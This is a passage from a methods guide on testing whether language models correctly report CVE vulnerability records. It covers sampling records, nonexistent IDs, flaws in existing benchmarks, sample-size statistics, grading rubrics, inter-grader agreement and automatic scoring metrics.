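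A set of new records also becomes outdated as later models are trained on more recent data. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a program that fetches NVD records published in any period the user sets. Its own records were published from January to July 2025. A model with training data up to December 2025 could have been trained on all of them, but a later user can choose a more recent period.

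Four properties with two levels each make 16 groups, so a sample of 400 records averages only 25 per group. It is usually better to stratify by the one or two properties that matter most, such as whether a record dates from before or after the cutoff, and let the others vary at random.

### Saving the source entries

On the day of the draw, the evaluator saves the raw NVD entry, the GHSA record if there is one, and the CVE Program's own record, each with its download time and last-modified date. Graders work from these copies because entries can change after publication. If the test measures how well a model uses the record, the search index should hold the same copies. Otherwise a model might correctly quote a newer entry and a grader would mark it wrong.

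Anyone can refresh AthenaBench by running its program, but two teams that use different windows will test models on different questions. Each team therefore has to publish its frozen question set along with its score.

The prompts, model settings, exact model names, dates and raw answers belong in the archive too. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks for nine settings each, such as the prompt template and the scoring rule, and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 settings from the documentation alone. If the raw answers are archived, an evaluator who finds a fault in the grading can regrade them without collecting new ones.

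### Writing the questions

Different kinds of question reveal different faults, so a test needs several.

| Kind | Example | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Single field | What is NVD's CVSS version 3 score for CVE-2016-3722? | Wrong or malformed values |
| Free description | Describe CVE-2016-3722 in two sentences. | Misattribution and unsupported additions |
| Remedy | Which versions fix CVE-2016-3722? | False versions, omissions and generic advice |
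| Identifier from description | Which CVE lets Jenkins users with several accounts stop others from logging in? | Confusion between neighboring records |
| No answer in the record | Which ransomware group first used CVE-2016-3722? | Invention where the model should abstain |

Small differences in wording matter. McClanahan and colleagues followed a good rule by using one fixed wording per field. But when they asked "What CPEs are affected by [CVE]?", none of the models returned a properly formed CPE name, so they had to grade vendors and products instead. A question in plain words would have avoided this.

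Their remedy question, "How do I mitigate [CVE]?", is close to what an administrator would type, but checking the answers by hand took so much work that they cut the sample from 540 CVEs to 72. Asking for the fixed versions produces answers that take much less work to grade. The open question is still worth asking about fewer records, because only an open question leaves room for the model to give generic advice.

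A question shouldn't give away the answer to another one. "Which Jenkins versions fix CVE-2016-3722?" reveals the product, so it would spoil a question that asks which product CVE-2016-3722 affects. For questions that ask for a CVE ID, the evaluator has to remove the ID from the description and check that the description fits only one record. "Jenkins creates a temporary file with default permissions" fits both CVE-2023-27899 and CVE-2023-27903. One task in *CTIConnect*, a 2026 benchmark by Cheng, Liu and colleagues, gives a weakness type and asks for a CVE that is an instance of it. Thousands of CVEs may qualify, so a fair grader has to accept any of them.

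The prompt must also allow the model to abstain. Abdullah and colleagues told ChatGPT to fill in six labeled fields and return the labels "without other text". This left little room to say that an ID was unknown, and may have encouraged some of the fabrications they found. They also noticed that answers were more detailed when the prompt said to name the affected product explicitly, and often vague when it didn't. Changing the prompt can therefore turn generic advice into hallucinations, or the reverse, even if the model stays the same.

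Before the full run, it helps to ask each model about 20 questions and read the raw answers. In one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, the script limited answers to five tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% only because the scoring program counted stray letters in the error messages as answers. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%.

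### Making IDs that do not exist

Questions about nonexistent IDs test whether a model will invent a whole record. Abdullah and colleagues checked their 100 fake IDs only against NVD, which may have no entry for a reserved ID.

CVE-2016-3722 would have passed that check as a fake ID for about seven weeks in 2016, between its reservation and its NVD entry. The Jenkins notice came out six days before the NVD entry. During those six days, a model with web search could have described the flaw correctly, and a grader relying on NVD would have marked the answer as fabricated. A script may also treat a rejected ID as missing, depending on how it queries NVD, but the correct answer in that case is that the CVE Program rejected the ID.

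A more careful procedure has four steps.

1. Take a real ID and change its last few digits, so that the fake has a normal length and range. Use an older year, because authorities are still publishing many of the IDs they reserved recently.
2. Look the result up on the CVE Program's own site, which distinguishes reserved, rejected and published IDs. Keep it only if it is none of these.
3. Search GHSA, vendors' notices and the web for the exact string, in case someone has used the ID ahead of the official record.
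4. Save the results with their dates, and repeat the searches after the last model has answered. If an ID has gained a record in the meantime, drop it.

An evaluator can add a few IDs that the numbering rules exclude, such as CVE-1997-3722, which cannot exist because CVE IDs start with the year 1999. Models may detect these IDs more easily, so they need a separate hallucination rate. Reserved IDs are also worth testing as their own group.

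The questions should cover both real and fake vulnerability IDs, with the same wording for each. When Abdullah and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether IDs were genuine, they used only fake ones. A model that doubted every ID would have scored 100% on that test, even though it would be useless to anyone asking about a real ID.

### What the existing question sets cover

An evaluator could save work by reusing a published set, but the main ones were built for other purposes.

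| Question set | Questions | Source of the reference answers | Main gap for testing advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, weakness and severity tasks | 1,000 CVE descriptions for each task, from 2024 | NVD | No questions that give only an ID |
| AthenaBench, weakness and severity tasks | 2,000 CVE descriptions for each task, from 2025 | NVD | The same, and no short descriptions |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 2,500 | Mostly GPT-4o, with human checks | Mostly general security knowledge |
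| AthenaBench, multiple choice | 3,000 | GPT-5, with model and human checks | Mostly general security knowledge |
| OmniVul | 23 for each of 2,000 CVEs | GPT-4o, reading retrieved text | Only the Linux kernel |
| CTIConnect | 1,860 | Links between databases and threat reports, with expert checks | No severity scores or fixed versions |

None of these sets has a task on nonexistent IDs. CTIConnect's design is closest to a test of retrieval, because Cheng and colleagues ask many of its questions both with and without retrieved text.

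AthenaBench's filters show how cleaning a dataset can narrow it. For the weakness task, Alam and colleagues removed duplicate descriptions, descriptions shorter than 25 words and records without exactly one CWE code. For the severity task, the minimum was 30 words. The description of CVE-2016-3722 has 28 words, so it is long enough for the weakness task but too short for the severity task. These rules make the reference answers more reliable, which suits a test of classification. But administrators also ask about flaws with one-line descriptions, which give a model less information and may lead it to guess more.

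In both CTIBench and AthenaBench, models predict severity from a description, but the two benchmarks rank models differently. Berriche and colleagues tested the same ten models on both and found a rank correlation of 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in scoring, so a higher rank on the newer benchmark does not show that a model has improved.

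OmniVul comes closest to covering the questions an administrator would ask. Its 23 attributes include the root cause, the privileges an attacker needs, the mitigation and the patched versions. For each CVE, Kandalam and colleagues gathered material from up to 13 sources into one file. A program then retrieved passages from the file, and GPT-4o used them to write the reference answer, or wrote "Not Found" if the passages didn't contain the answer.

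The reference answer can depend on which model wrote it. Kandalam and colleagues print three models' accounts of how attackers could exploit CVE-2002-2438, a flaw that let network traffic bypass firewalls. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph, Llama 3 wrote one sentence, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote "Not found". If they had chosen Gemini to write the reference answer, a correct description of the attack would have disagreed with it. Two annotators each spent about 50 hours checking the answers for 100 CVEs and mostly gave them high marks. For another 200 CVEs, an automatic judge treated the retrieved passages as the truth, so it could not detect when the search had missed the right passage.

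### What multiple-choice and machine-written questions miss

A multiple-choice question cannot show what a model would invent. If the options for a fixed version are 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5, the model cannot answer "3.0", leave out the LTS version or add a made-up claim about ransomware. It also cannot abstain unless that is one of the options.

Guessing also inflates the score. With five options, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will get 50% + 50%/5 = 60%. The same model might give false answers to half of the equivalent open questions.

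Questions that a model writes from a document are usually about what the document contains, so the set will have few questions where the correct response is to abstain. Such questions also tend to be clear and complete, while a real user may mistype an ID or name the wrong product.

Reference answers can also be wrong. When Alam and colleagues checked the questions GPT-4o wrote for CTIBench, they found some with several correct options and others where the marked answer was wrong. For CTIBench, people reviewed a sample of about 3,000 questions by hand. For AthenaBench, GPT-5 and Gemini Pro first answered all 3,879 questions, and people reviewed only those where at least one model's answer differed from the marked one. They removed 279 questions and kept 126 after correcting the options. But GPT-5 had also written the questions, so it was likely to repeat its own mistakes when answering them,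 and nobody reviewed a question if Gemini Pro gave the same wrong answer.

Models often make the same mistakes. On CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, the errors of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 correlated at 0.52, and all five models missed the same 293 questions. Disagreement between models is a rough guide to bad references. Berriche and colleagues used it to flag 1,140 questions across their benchmarks. An automated check with web search covered 998 of these and confirmed reference errors in 238 (24%), while about 65% were false alarms. The 24% applies only to questions on which models disagreed with the reference, so it is not the benchmarks' overall error rate.

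Errors in the reference answers distort results most when models make few mistakes. Suppose a model with the record in its prompt answers 6 of 200 questions wrongly, and 4 other questions have wrong reference answers. The measured error rate will be 5%, although the true rate is 3%. A person should therefore compare every reference answer with the saved entry, which is feasible for a few hundred questions.

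Adding more questions of a familiar kind may not help much. Berriche and colleagues found that a single factor, roughly a model's overall strength, accounted for 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 tasks. It is unknown whether the tendency to invent records follows the same pattern, because such benchmarks seldom test it, and that is a reason to include nonexistent IDs in the sample.

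### How many questions are enough

Abdullah and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 about their 100 fake IDs, and it detected none. The true detection rate could still be above zero. The textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is useless here because it gives zero when *p* is zero. The Wilson interval works better for rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate *p* in *n* trials, its limits are

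(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When *p* is zero, the upper limit simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which is 3.84/103.84, or about 3.7%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that detects one fake in 30. This interval covers only the luck of the draw. It does not allow for a different prompt, a newer model or fakes that turn out to be real.

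| Questions | 95% interval if 20% of answers are false | Upper limit if no answers are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% to 33% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 13% to 29% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 15% to 26% | 1.9% |
| 400 | 16% to 24% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 18% to 23% | 0.4% |

When sets of questions are small, a difference in accuracy between them can be due to chance. In another CTIBench task, models read 50 threat reports and named the hacking group responsible. GPT-4 was right about 18 of the 31 reports from before its cutoff (58%, Wilson interval 41% to 74%) and 8 of the 19 from after it (42%, Wilson interval 23% to 64%). The intervals are too wide to tell whether GPT-4 did better on the earlier reports because it remembered them or by chance.

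The table assumes independent questions, but questions about the same CVE are not independent, because a search that returns the wrong record can make all the answers wrong. With *m* questions per record and a correlation of *r* between their results, the effective sample size is the total number of questions divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Five questions on each of 100 records, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 500/3 = 167 independent questions. OmniVul's 46,000 question-answer pairs are similarly clustered, since they come from only 2,000 CVEs. For a fixed amount of grading, more records are generally better than more questions per record.

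The evaluator should measure the effect of retrieval by asking the same model the same questions with and without the record. Suppose the results for 200 questions are as follows, with abstentions counted as not correct.

| | Correct with the record | Not correct with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from memory | 90 | 8 |
| Not correct from memory | 60 | 42 |

With retrieval, accuracy rises from 49% to 75%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the change, using only the questions whose result changed. Retrieval corrected 60 wrong answers and made 8 correct answers wrong. If it made no difference, the 68 changes should split about evenly. The statistic is (60 − 8)²/(60 + 8) = 2,704/68 ≈ 39.8, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in a billion trials. With fewer than about 25 changes, an exact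 binomial test is safer.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise because both conditions use the same questions, so differences in difficulty cancel out. In this example, the 95% interval for the 26-point gain is about 19 to 33 points. With a separate set of 200 questions for each condition, the interval would be about 17 to 35 points, and matching the precision of the paired design would take roughly 320 questions per condition.

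Pairing helps more when retrieval changes few answers. If retrieval corrects 10 answers and spoils 1, raising the number correct from 150 to 159 out of 200, the exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.01. An unpaired comparison of the same totals would be far from significant. Pairing also identifies the spoiled answers, which a comparison of averages would hide, so an evaluator can read them one by one.

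In OmniVul's main question-answering test, Kandalam and colleagues asked each model only about the CVEs it had correctly identified in an earlier step. The models may therefore have answered questions about different vulnerabilities, so their results cannot be cleanly paired. A better design is to give every model the same questions, chosen in advance, and count failures at every step.

If there are several questions about each record, McNemar's test will overstate the certainty. A paired bootstrap can correct for this. A program draws records at random with replacement, keeps all the answers about each record together in both conditions, and recomputes the difference between the conditions several thousand times. Berriche and colleagues resampled 5,000 times, drawing individual questions rather than whole records, to check whether changes in model rankings were due to chance. The program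 should treat a batch of advisories, such as those for the seven Jenkins flaws of May 2016, as one unit if the model is likely to confuse them.

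## Grading answers by hand against the source entry

A test of 200 questions, each asked with and without the record, produces 400 answers to grade. Even if a program does most of the grading, the evaluator needs a few hundred human labels to check it against. With written rules, another person grading the same answers against the same saved entries would get nearly the same hallucination rate.

### From an answer to a set of labels

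Graders should work from a shuffled list of answers that hides the model's name and whether it had the record. Otherwise, a grader who expects retrieval to help may be more generous to answers written with the record. Some answers will still reveal that the model had it, through phrases like "according to the supplied record".

Two graders then work through each answer separately.

1. Set aside abstentions, which make no claims to check.
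2. Compare the product and flaw in the answer with the saved entry, to see whether the answer concerns the right vulnerability.
3. Split the answer into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
4. Match each claim to a field of the entry.
5. Copy out the words in the entry that support or contradict the claim, or write "none".
6. Choose one of the nine labels, such as "contradicted" or "misattributed".
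7. Calculate how often the two graders agree, and only then settle their differences.

McClanahan and colleagues graded remedies only for answers that passed the identity check. ChatGPT's Linux advice for CVE-2016-1717 failed this check because NVD's entry describes a memory corruption flaw in Apple's Disk Images component, which lets local users gain privileges or cause a denial of service. The researchers saw "some academic merit but no operational basis" in grading the instructions. Marking them "correct" would credit an answer that leaves the flaw open on a Mac, even if the advice is accurate for Linux. A grader would also need a separate Linux source to check the advice.

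The rubric has four grades for answers about the right vulnerability: no mitigation, non-specific, specific but incorrect, and specific and correct. For answers about the wrong vulnerability, it records whether the product was right. This helps with the seven flaws that Jenkins fixed in the same releases, because advice meant for one also works for the others.

It therefore makes sense to skip checking the remedy only when the answer names the wrong product. In that case, the grader marks the product as contradicted, counts any specific remedy as a hallucination without checking it, and goes on to grade any score or date in the answer. If the product is right but the flaw is wrong, the grader must still label each claim separately.

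People split sentences into claims differently. "Remote authenticated users with multiple accounts" could be one claim or three, and small words such as "all" and "only" often add a claim of their own. The graders can't compare labels unless they have labeled the same items, so one person should split the answers for both.

Suppose a model answers: "CVE-2016-3722 affects all Jenkins releases before 2.3. An attacker without an account can lock users out. NVD's CVSS version 3 score is 4.3." The completed grading sheet would look like this:

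| Claim | Field | Text in NVD's entry | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-line releases before 2.3 are vulnerable | Versions | "Jenkins before 2.3" | Correct |
| All LTS releases before 2.3 are vulnerable | Versions | "LTS before 1.651.2" | Contradicted |
| The attacker needs no account | Description, vector | "remote authenticated users"; PR:L | Contradicted |
| Users are locked out | Description | "unable to login" | Correct |
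| The score is 4.3 | Severity | 4.3 | Correct |

Copying out the text of the source entry before choosing a label keeps graders from relying on what they remember about the flaw. It also makes disputes quicker to settle, because each grader can see which text the other used.

### Severity scores and vectors

McClanahan and colleagues' three grades work well for scores. For CVE-2016-3722, an answer of 4.3 is Correct, 6.5 is Incorrect and 43 is Impossible. But taken literally, their rule would also make "4.30" Impossible because it has two decimal places, even though INCIBE prints the score that way. Graders should ignore differences in form that don't change the meaning, such as "4.30" for "4.3" or GHSA's "moderate" for NVD's "medium".

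Disagreement between official sources is a bigger problem. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared 44,180 CVEs that both NVD and a numbering authority had scored. For 194 of the 266 authorities (73%), the median record differed from NVD's in at least one of the eight ratings. Final scores can also differ widely. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026), a study of automated vulnerability assessment, cites CVE-2023-29578, which NVD scores at 8.8 and the security company Snyk at 5.5.

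If the question asks for NVD's score, an answer of 5.5 is contradicted. The grader should note that it matches Snyk's score, because repeating another body's score is a different mistake from inventing a number. If the question doesn't name a source, which is common with real users, the grader should accept a score from any body on a list chosen in advance.

The saved entry should also name who assigned the score. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that NIST would no longer routinely add its own score when the numbering authority had supplied one. NVD pages also display scores from other bodies, so the only score on a newer page may not be NVD's own.

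McClanahan and colleagues also measured the average distance between a model's severity score and the true score. This distinguishes small errors from large ones, but it can make a model that always gives a middling score look more accurate than it is. Small errors can also matter, since 6.9 is medium and 7.0 is high.

For vectors they required a match on the whole string. Zhang and colleagues instead count the ratings that differ (the Hamming distance). If a model gives the Jenkins vector but ends it with A:H instead of A:L, the distance is 1. Counting differences helps an evaluator find which ratings a model gets wrong, but an exact match is the better main measure because the count gives too much credit to stock answers. For example, the vector for a typical critical flaw, which requires no account (PR:N) and causes a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (C:H/I:H/A:H),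 has a CVSS score of 9.8 and still agrees with the Jenkins vector on the other four of the eight ratings.

Graders should remove the "CVSS:3.0/" prefix from GHSA's vector before comparing vectors. Version 2 vectors use different codes, such as Au:S when an attacker must log in, so a version 2 vector presented as version 3 is malformed.

Graders also shouldn't accept a vector just because it seems to fit the description. Zhang and colleagues found that Microsoft had given different vectors to flaws with identical descriptions. The sources in their data differed mostly on attack complexity, user interaction and impact. When an answer differs from the entry only on these, it's worth checking whether the model has repeated the numbering authority's vector.

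### Products

McClanahan and colleagues graded each list of affected products as a set of vendor-product pairs. NVD has two pairs for CVE-2016-3722: Jenkins from the Jenkins project and OpenShift from Red Hat. The examples below are invented.

| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Correct | Every pair in the entry and no others | Jenkins and Red Hat OpenShift |
| Correct but Incomplete | Some of the entry's pairs and no others | Jenkins |
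| Partially Incorrect | At least one right pair and one wrong pair | Jenkins and JetBrains TeamCity |
| Fully Incorrect | Only wrong pairs | JetBrains TeamCity |
| Impossible | No meaningful pair | "Various web applications" |

An answer with both correct products and one extra gets the same grade, "Partially Incorrect", as an answer with one correct product and nine false ones. Recording the number of missing pairs (omissions) and added pairs (hallucinations) distinguishes such answers.

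Graders also need rules for matching names. Under a strict reading, "CloudBees Jenkins" is now Fully Incorrect because the vendor is wrong, even though an administrator would look at the right software. Writing a list of accepted aliases before grading avoids arguments over such cases.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports*, compared names across thousands of reports, counting two names as a match if they had at least as many matching words as unmatched ones. This rule correctly matches "Microsoft Internet Explorer" with "Internet Explorer", but it would also match "Red Hat OpenShift" with "Red Hat Satellite", a different product, so a person should confirm the matches.

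The evaluator also has to choose which part of the entry to grade against. For CVE-2016-1717, NVD's description names iOS, OS X and tvOS, but NVD later added watchOS to the product list. An answer that includes watchOS is therefore correct according to the product list but unsupported by the description. The product list is the better reference for a question about products, if graders use the copy saved on the day of the draw.

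### Dates and version ranges

A date is correct only for a particular event and source. For CVE-2016-3722, "May 2016" correctly answers "In which month did NVD publish this record?" but is incomplete if the question asks for the day. Graders should allow a one-day difference for time zones. CIRCL's copy of the GHSA record gives the time as 03:57 UTC on 14 May 2022, when it was still 13 May in New York.

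Version ranges are harder to grade because two differently worded ranges can cover the same releases. The Jenkins notice lists main-line releases "up to and including 2.2", while NVD's description has "before 2.3". These ranges match only because Jenkins released nothing between 2.2 and 2.3.

Dong and colleagues handle this by turning each phrase into a list of releases. They rewrite "1.4 and earlier" as "≤ 1.4", then use a directory of known versions to expand it to 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Two lists match strictly if they are identical and loosely if one contains the other. A list with too many versions is an overclaim, and one with too few is an underclaim. They used these terms to compare NVD with other sources, but the terms suit model answers equally well.

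Jenkins needs two such lists, one for the main line and one for LTS. An answer can be right for one and wrong for the other.

| Answer about vulnerable versions | Main line | LTS |
|---|---|---|
| "Before 2.3, and LTS before 1.651.2" | Correct | Correct |
| "Up to 2.2, and LTS up to 1.651.1" | Correct | Correct |
| "All releases before 2.3" | Correct | Overclaim, because 1.651.2 is already patched |
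| "All releases before 1.651.2" | Underclaim, because 1.652 to 2.2 are vulnerable | Correct |

Someone running LTS 1.651.2 who reads "all releases before 2.3" will plan an unnecessary upgrade. The last answer is more dangerous, because someone running 2.1 would conclude from it that the server is safe. It leaves out 17 vulnerable releases, including previews, based on the list in OSV's *GHSA-7vvj-qqvj-h8mc*, a record for another of the seven flaws.

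That record lists separate version ranges for the two branches, and the main line's range runs from 1.652 to the fix in 2.3. GHSA's record for CVE-2016-3722 lacks the LTS range, so a grader using it should take the version limits from the description.

Claims about fixes need slightly different treatment. "Jenkins 2.3 fixes it" is only incomplete, whereas "All releases before 2.3 are vulnerable" is false.

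Each product in an answer also needs its own grade. For CVE-2005-4134, Dong and colleagues found that NVD listed Firefox "up to (including) 1.5" where the CVE description had only 1.5. For the K-Meleon browser, NVD listed versions only up to 0.9, although the description covered everything before 0.9.12. A single grade for the whole answer would not show that one error adds versions and the other omits them.

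If the report needs one result per field, a partly wrong range should count as wrong. McClanahan and colleagues followed that rule when they graded advisory summaries, reasoning that operators can't rely on partly correct information.

### Descriptions, and the trouble with a single evaluator

Abdullah and colleagues defined the five levels of their similarity scale as follows. The examples here are constructed for CVE-2016-3722.

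| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Totally Different | Entirely unrelated | A memory flaw in an image library |
| Quite Different | Some connection, but most information differs | Jenkins redirects users to another website |
| Somewhat Different | Significant connection, but details or structure differ | Jenkins users can lock others out by guessing passwords |
| Quite Similar | Mostly the same, with minor differences | The original description without the LTS version |
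| Similar | The same or fully aligned | The original description |

The scale gives high marks to descriptions with dangerous version errors, and its categories have vague boundaries. A grader could rate an accurate but reordered paraphrase "Somewhat Different" because the structure has changed, or "Similar" because the meaning is the same.

One evaluator made all these judgments. Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge that the process might be subjective and that other researchers might have classified the answers differently. A single evaluator can apply a rule consistently but in an unusual way, and readers could not detect this from the results. This matters more for answers near the middle of the scale than for answers about an unrelated product, which almost anyone would call "Totally Different".

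A second grader only needs to grade a sample of the claims. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) describes a planned study of proposed code changes in which two authors will independently label two samples of 360 items. Comparing two graders' labels on a similar sample of claims would show whether the grading rules are clear enough for one person to grade the rest.

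### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement between graders can overstate their reliability, because two people who randomly labeled claims as hallucinated or not would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

| | Grader B: hallucination | Grader B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: hallucination | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Grader A: not | 5 | 45 | 50 |
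| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 45 = 85 claims, so the observed agreement is 0.85. Grader A chose "hallucination" 50% of the time and grader B 45%. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose it for 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of claims, and both would choose "not" for 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.50. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the graders achieved:

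κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) sets out a common scale on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common minimum but notes that many texts set the minimum at 0.80. With only 100 claims, the 95% interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.56 to 0.84, so the true kappa for these graders could be below 0.60 or above 0.80.

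In the table, grader A's hallucination rate is 50% and grader B's is 45%. If they reconsider only the 15 disputed claims, the final rate could be anything from 40% to 55%. Detecting a five-point effect of retrieval requires clearer grading rules.

When hallucinations are rare, as they may be when the model has the record, kappa can be low even though the graders agree on almost every claim. Suppose two graders check 100 claims. Both mark the same 1 as a hallucination, each marks 2 more that the other doesn't, and they agree that the remaining 95 are fine. Agreement is 96%, but chance agreement is 94.2%, so kappa is only 0.31. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) reports a more extreme case, in which two annotators agreed 98.99% of the time about a rare label and kappa was nearly zero.

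Researchers interpret such results in different ways. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* treats the low value as a paradox and recommends also reporting raw agreement and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In the example above, AC1 is 0.96. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* takes a low kappa on a rare label as a sign that graders disagree about which items should get it. The second interpretation is more useful for hallucinations because the test is meant to count false claims, and the two graders agreed on only 1 of the 5 claims that either thought false. Publishing the four numbers in the table lets readers judge for themselves.

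Kappa can also be undefined. In *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, two annotators rated a model's analysis of 50 code snippets and gave every one the top score. Observed and chance agreement are both 1, so the formula gives 0/0. The annotators gave identical ratings for 48 of 50 screenshots, and one of the two disagreements concerned a model that had mistaken a calculator for a hex editor.

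Security studies report a wide range of kappa values, partly because their tasks differ. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), two coders checked programs for listed types of weakness and reached a kappa of 0.962. In *AiCEF* (2022), two annotators sorted 24,594 terms from security incident reports into attackers, attacks, victims and irrelevant terms, with a kappa of 0.98.

Agreement was lower in *VICBench* (2026), where annotators searched for the code change that introduced each of 100 vulnerabilities. They chose the same change in 71 cases, for a kappa of 0.707. The graders in the worked table had almost the same kappa, although they agreed 85% of the time. The annotators had many changes to choose from, so their chance agreement was only 1.15%, compared with 50% for the graders. Kappas from tasks with different numbers of options are therefore hard to compare.

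Judging vulnerability descriptions may be harder still. In *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions*, five experienced evaluators marked a system's output for 384 CVEs as true or false. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders), was below 0.2 in some cases at one stage, though it was substantial in the end. This is a good reason to grade about 20 answers as a trial and rewrite any rule that produces disputes.

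High agreement between annotators doesn't show that the grading rules measure the right thing. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition on detecting hallucinations, two annotators graded answers from 17 models and reached kappas of 0.94 to 0.98. Under their guidelines, a wrong answer is an error rather than a hallucination if the model expresses uncertainty, whereas the rule recommended here counts it as a hallucination. Two teams using these different rules could publish different hallucination rates for the same answers, even if the annotators within each team agreed almost perfectly.

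With nine labels, it helps to calculate kappa twice, once for the exact label and once for whether the claim is a hallucination. If one grader labels a claim "contradicted" and another labels it "misattributed", they disagree about the cause, but both count the claim toward the hallucination rate. For an ordered scale like Abdullah and colleagues', a weighted kappa penalizes a one-level difference less than a four-level difference.

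### Settling disagreements

Graders should calculate kappa before they discuss anything, as the plan for the pull request study specifies. After discussion, a high kappa shows only that they reached a compromise.

When two graders disagree, they can compare the text each copied from the entry. Often one has missed a line, such as the LTS limit. If they still disagree, a third person decides. When a dispute exposes a gap in the rules, the graders should fix the rule and recheck every claim it affects, including those they had agreed on.

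Dropping the disputed claims is quicker but can change the result. In the worked table, it would leave 40 hallucinations among 85 claims, or 47%, and remove the cases that were hardest to judge. It's better to keep every claim and save both original labels beside the final one, so readers can recalculate the rate under a different rule.

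## Grading answers automatically

At their pace, Kandalam and colleagues' two annotators would each need about 1,000 hours to check the answers for all 2,000 CVEs in OmniVul by hand. Automatic grading is much faster, but every method makes mistakes, and an evaluator needs hand-graded answers to find out how many.

### Exact match

Exact match suits fields with a single right value, such as a score, vector, date or weakness code. A program extracts the value from the answer, converts it to a standard form (so that "4.30" becomes "4.3") and compares it with the saved entry. Alam and colleagues could grade CTIBench's weakness and severity tasks against stored answers because each question has one correct value.

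The weak point of automatic grading is extracting the answer from the model's response. In "The CVSS version 3 score is 4.3", a program that takes the first number it finds will read the score as 3. Asking the model for a fixed format reduces these errors. If the program still can't parse an answer, a person should look at it, since it may be an abstention. Exact match also ignores everything outside the requested field, so an answer with the right CVSS score and an invented claim about ransomware is still marked correct.

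### Word overlap and embedding similarity

ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of two texts matches. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The precision *P* is the length of that series divided by the length of the answer, and the recall *R* is the length of the series divided by the length of the reference. The usual score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

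Suppose the reference answer is "Jenkins 2.3 and LTS 1.651.2 fix the flaw", which has eight words if each version number counts as one.

| Answer | Shared words, in order | *P* | *R* | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jenkins 2.2 and LTS 1.651.2 fix the flaw" | 7 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0.88 |
| "Upgrade to version 2.3, or to 1.651.2 on the long-term support line" | 3 | 3/12 | 3/8 | 0.30 |

The wrong answer scores almost three times as high as the right one.

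Embedding similarity is better at recognizing paraphrases than word matching is. The cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings, *a* and *b*, is *a*·*b*/(|*a*||*b*|), which is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings. *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions* gives the example of CVE-2012-0045, which one database describes as a failure of KVM, Linux's virtualization software, to handle the "0f05 opcode", while another attributes it to KVM's handling of syscall instructions. The two phrases mean the same thing, because 0f05 is the machine code for syscall, but they share almost no words.

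Changing "2.3" to "2.2" usually has little effect on an embedding, since the rest of the sentence stays the same. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that neighboring records are also similar, and wrong answers in its tests could still score near 0.8.

Fayyazi and colleagues used both measures in ProveRAG to compare passages from the system's answers with passages from its sources. They print five examples with the verdicts of ProveRAG's own judge.

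| Answer | Verdict | Cosine similarity | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of CVE-2024-0267, GPT-4o-mini | Accurate | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Mitigation of CVE-2024-0244, GPT-4o-mini | Accurate | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Mitigation of CVE-2024-0925, GPT-4o-mini | Omission | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Exploitation of CVE-2024-0338, GPT-4o-mini | Hallucination | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Exploitation of CVE-2024-0267, Llama-3.1-8B | Omission | 0.31 | 0.00 |

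The ROUGE-L scores of the hallucination and one of the accurate answers differ by only 0.06. Their cosine similarities differ more, but that accurate answer's cosine similarity is close to that of an omission. The scores also don't independently confirm the judge's verdicts, because the judge chose the passages that were scored. For accurate answers, it was told to extract segments that "align perfectly", which would produce high similarity even if the rest of the answer was wrong.

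### Entailment models

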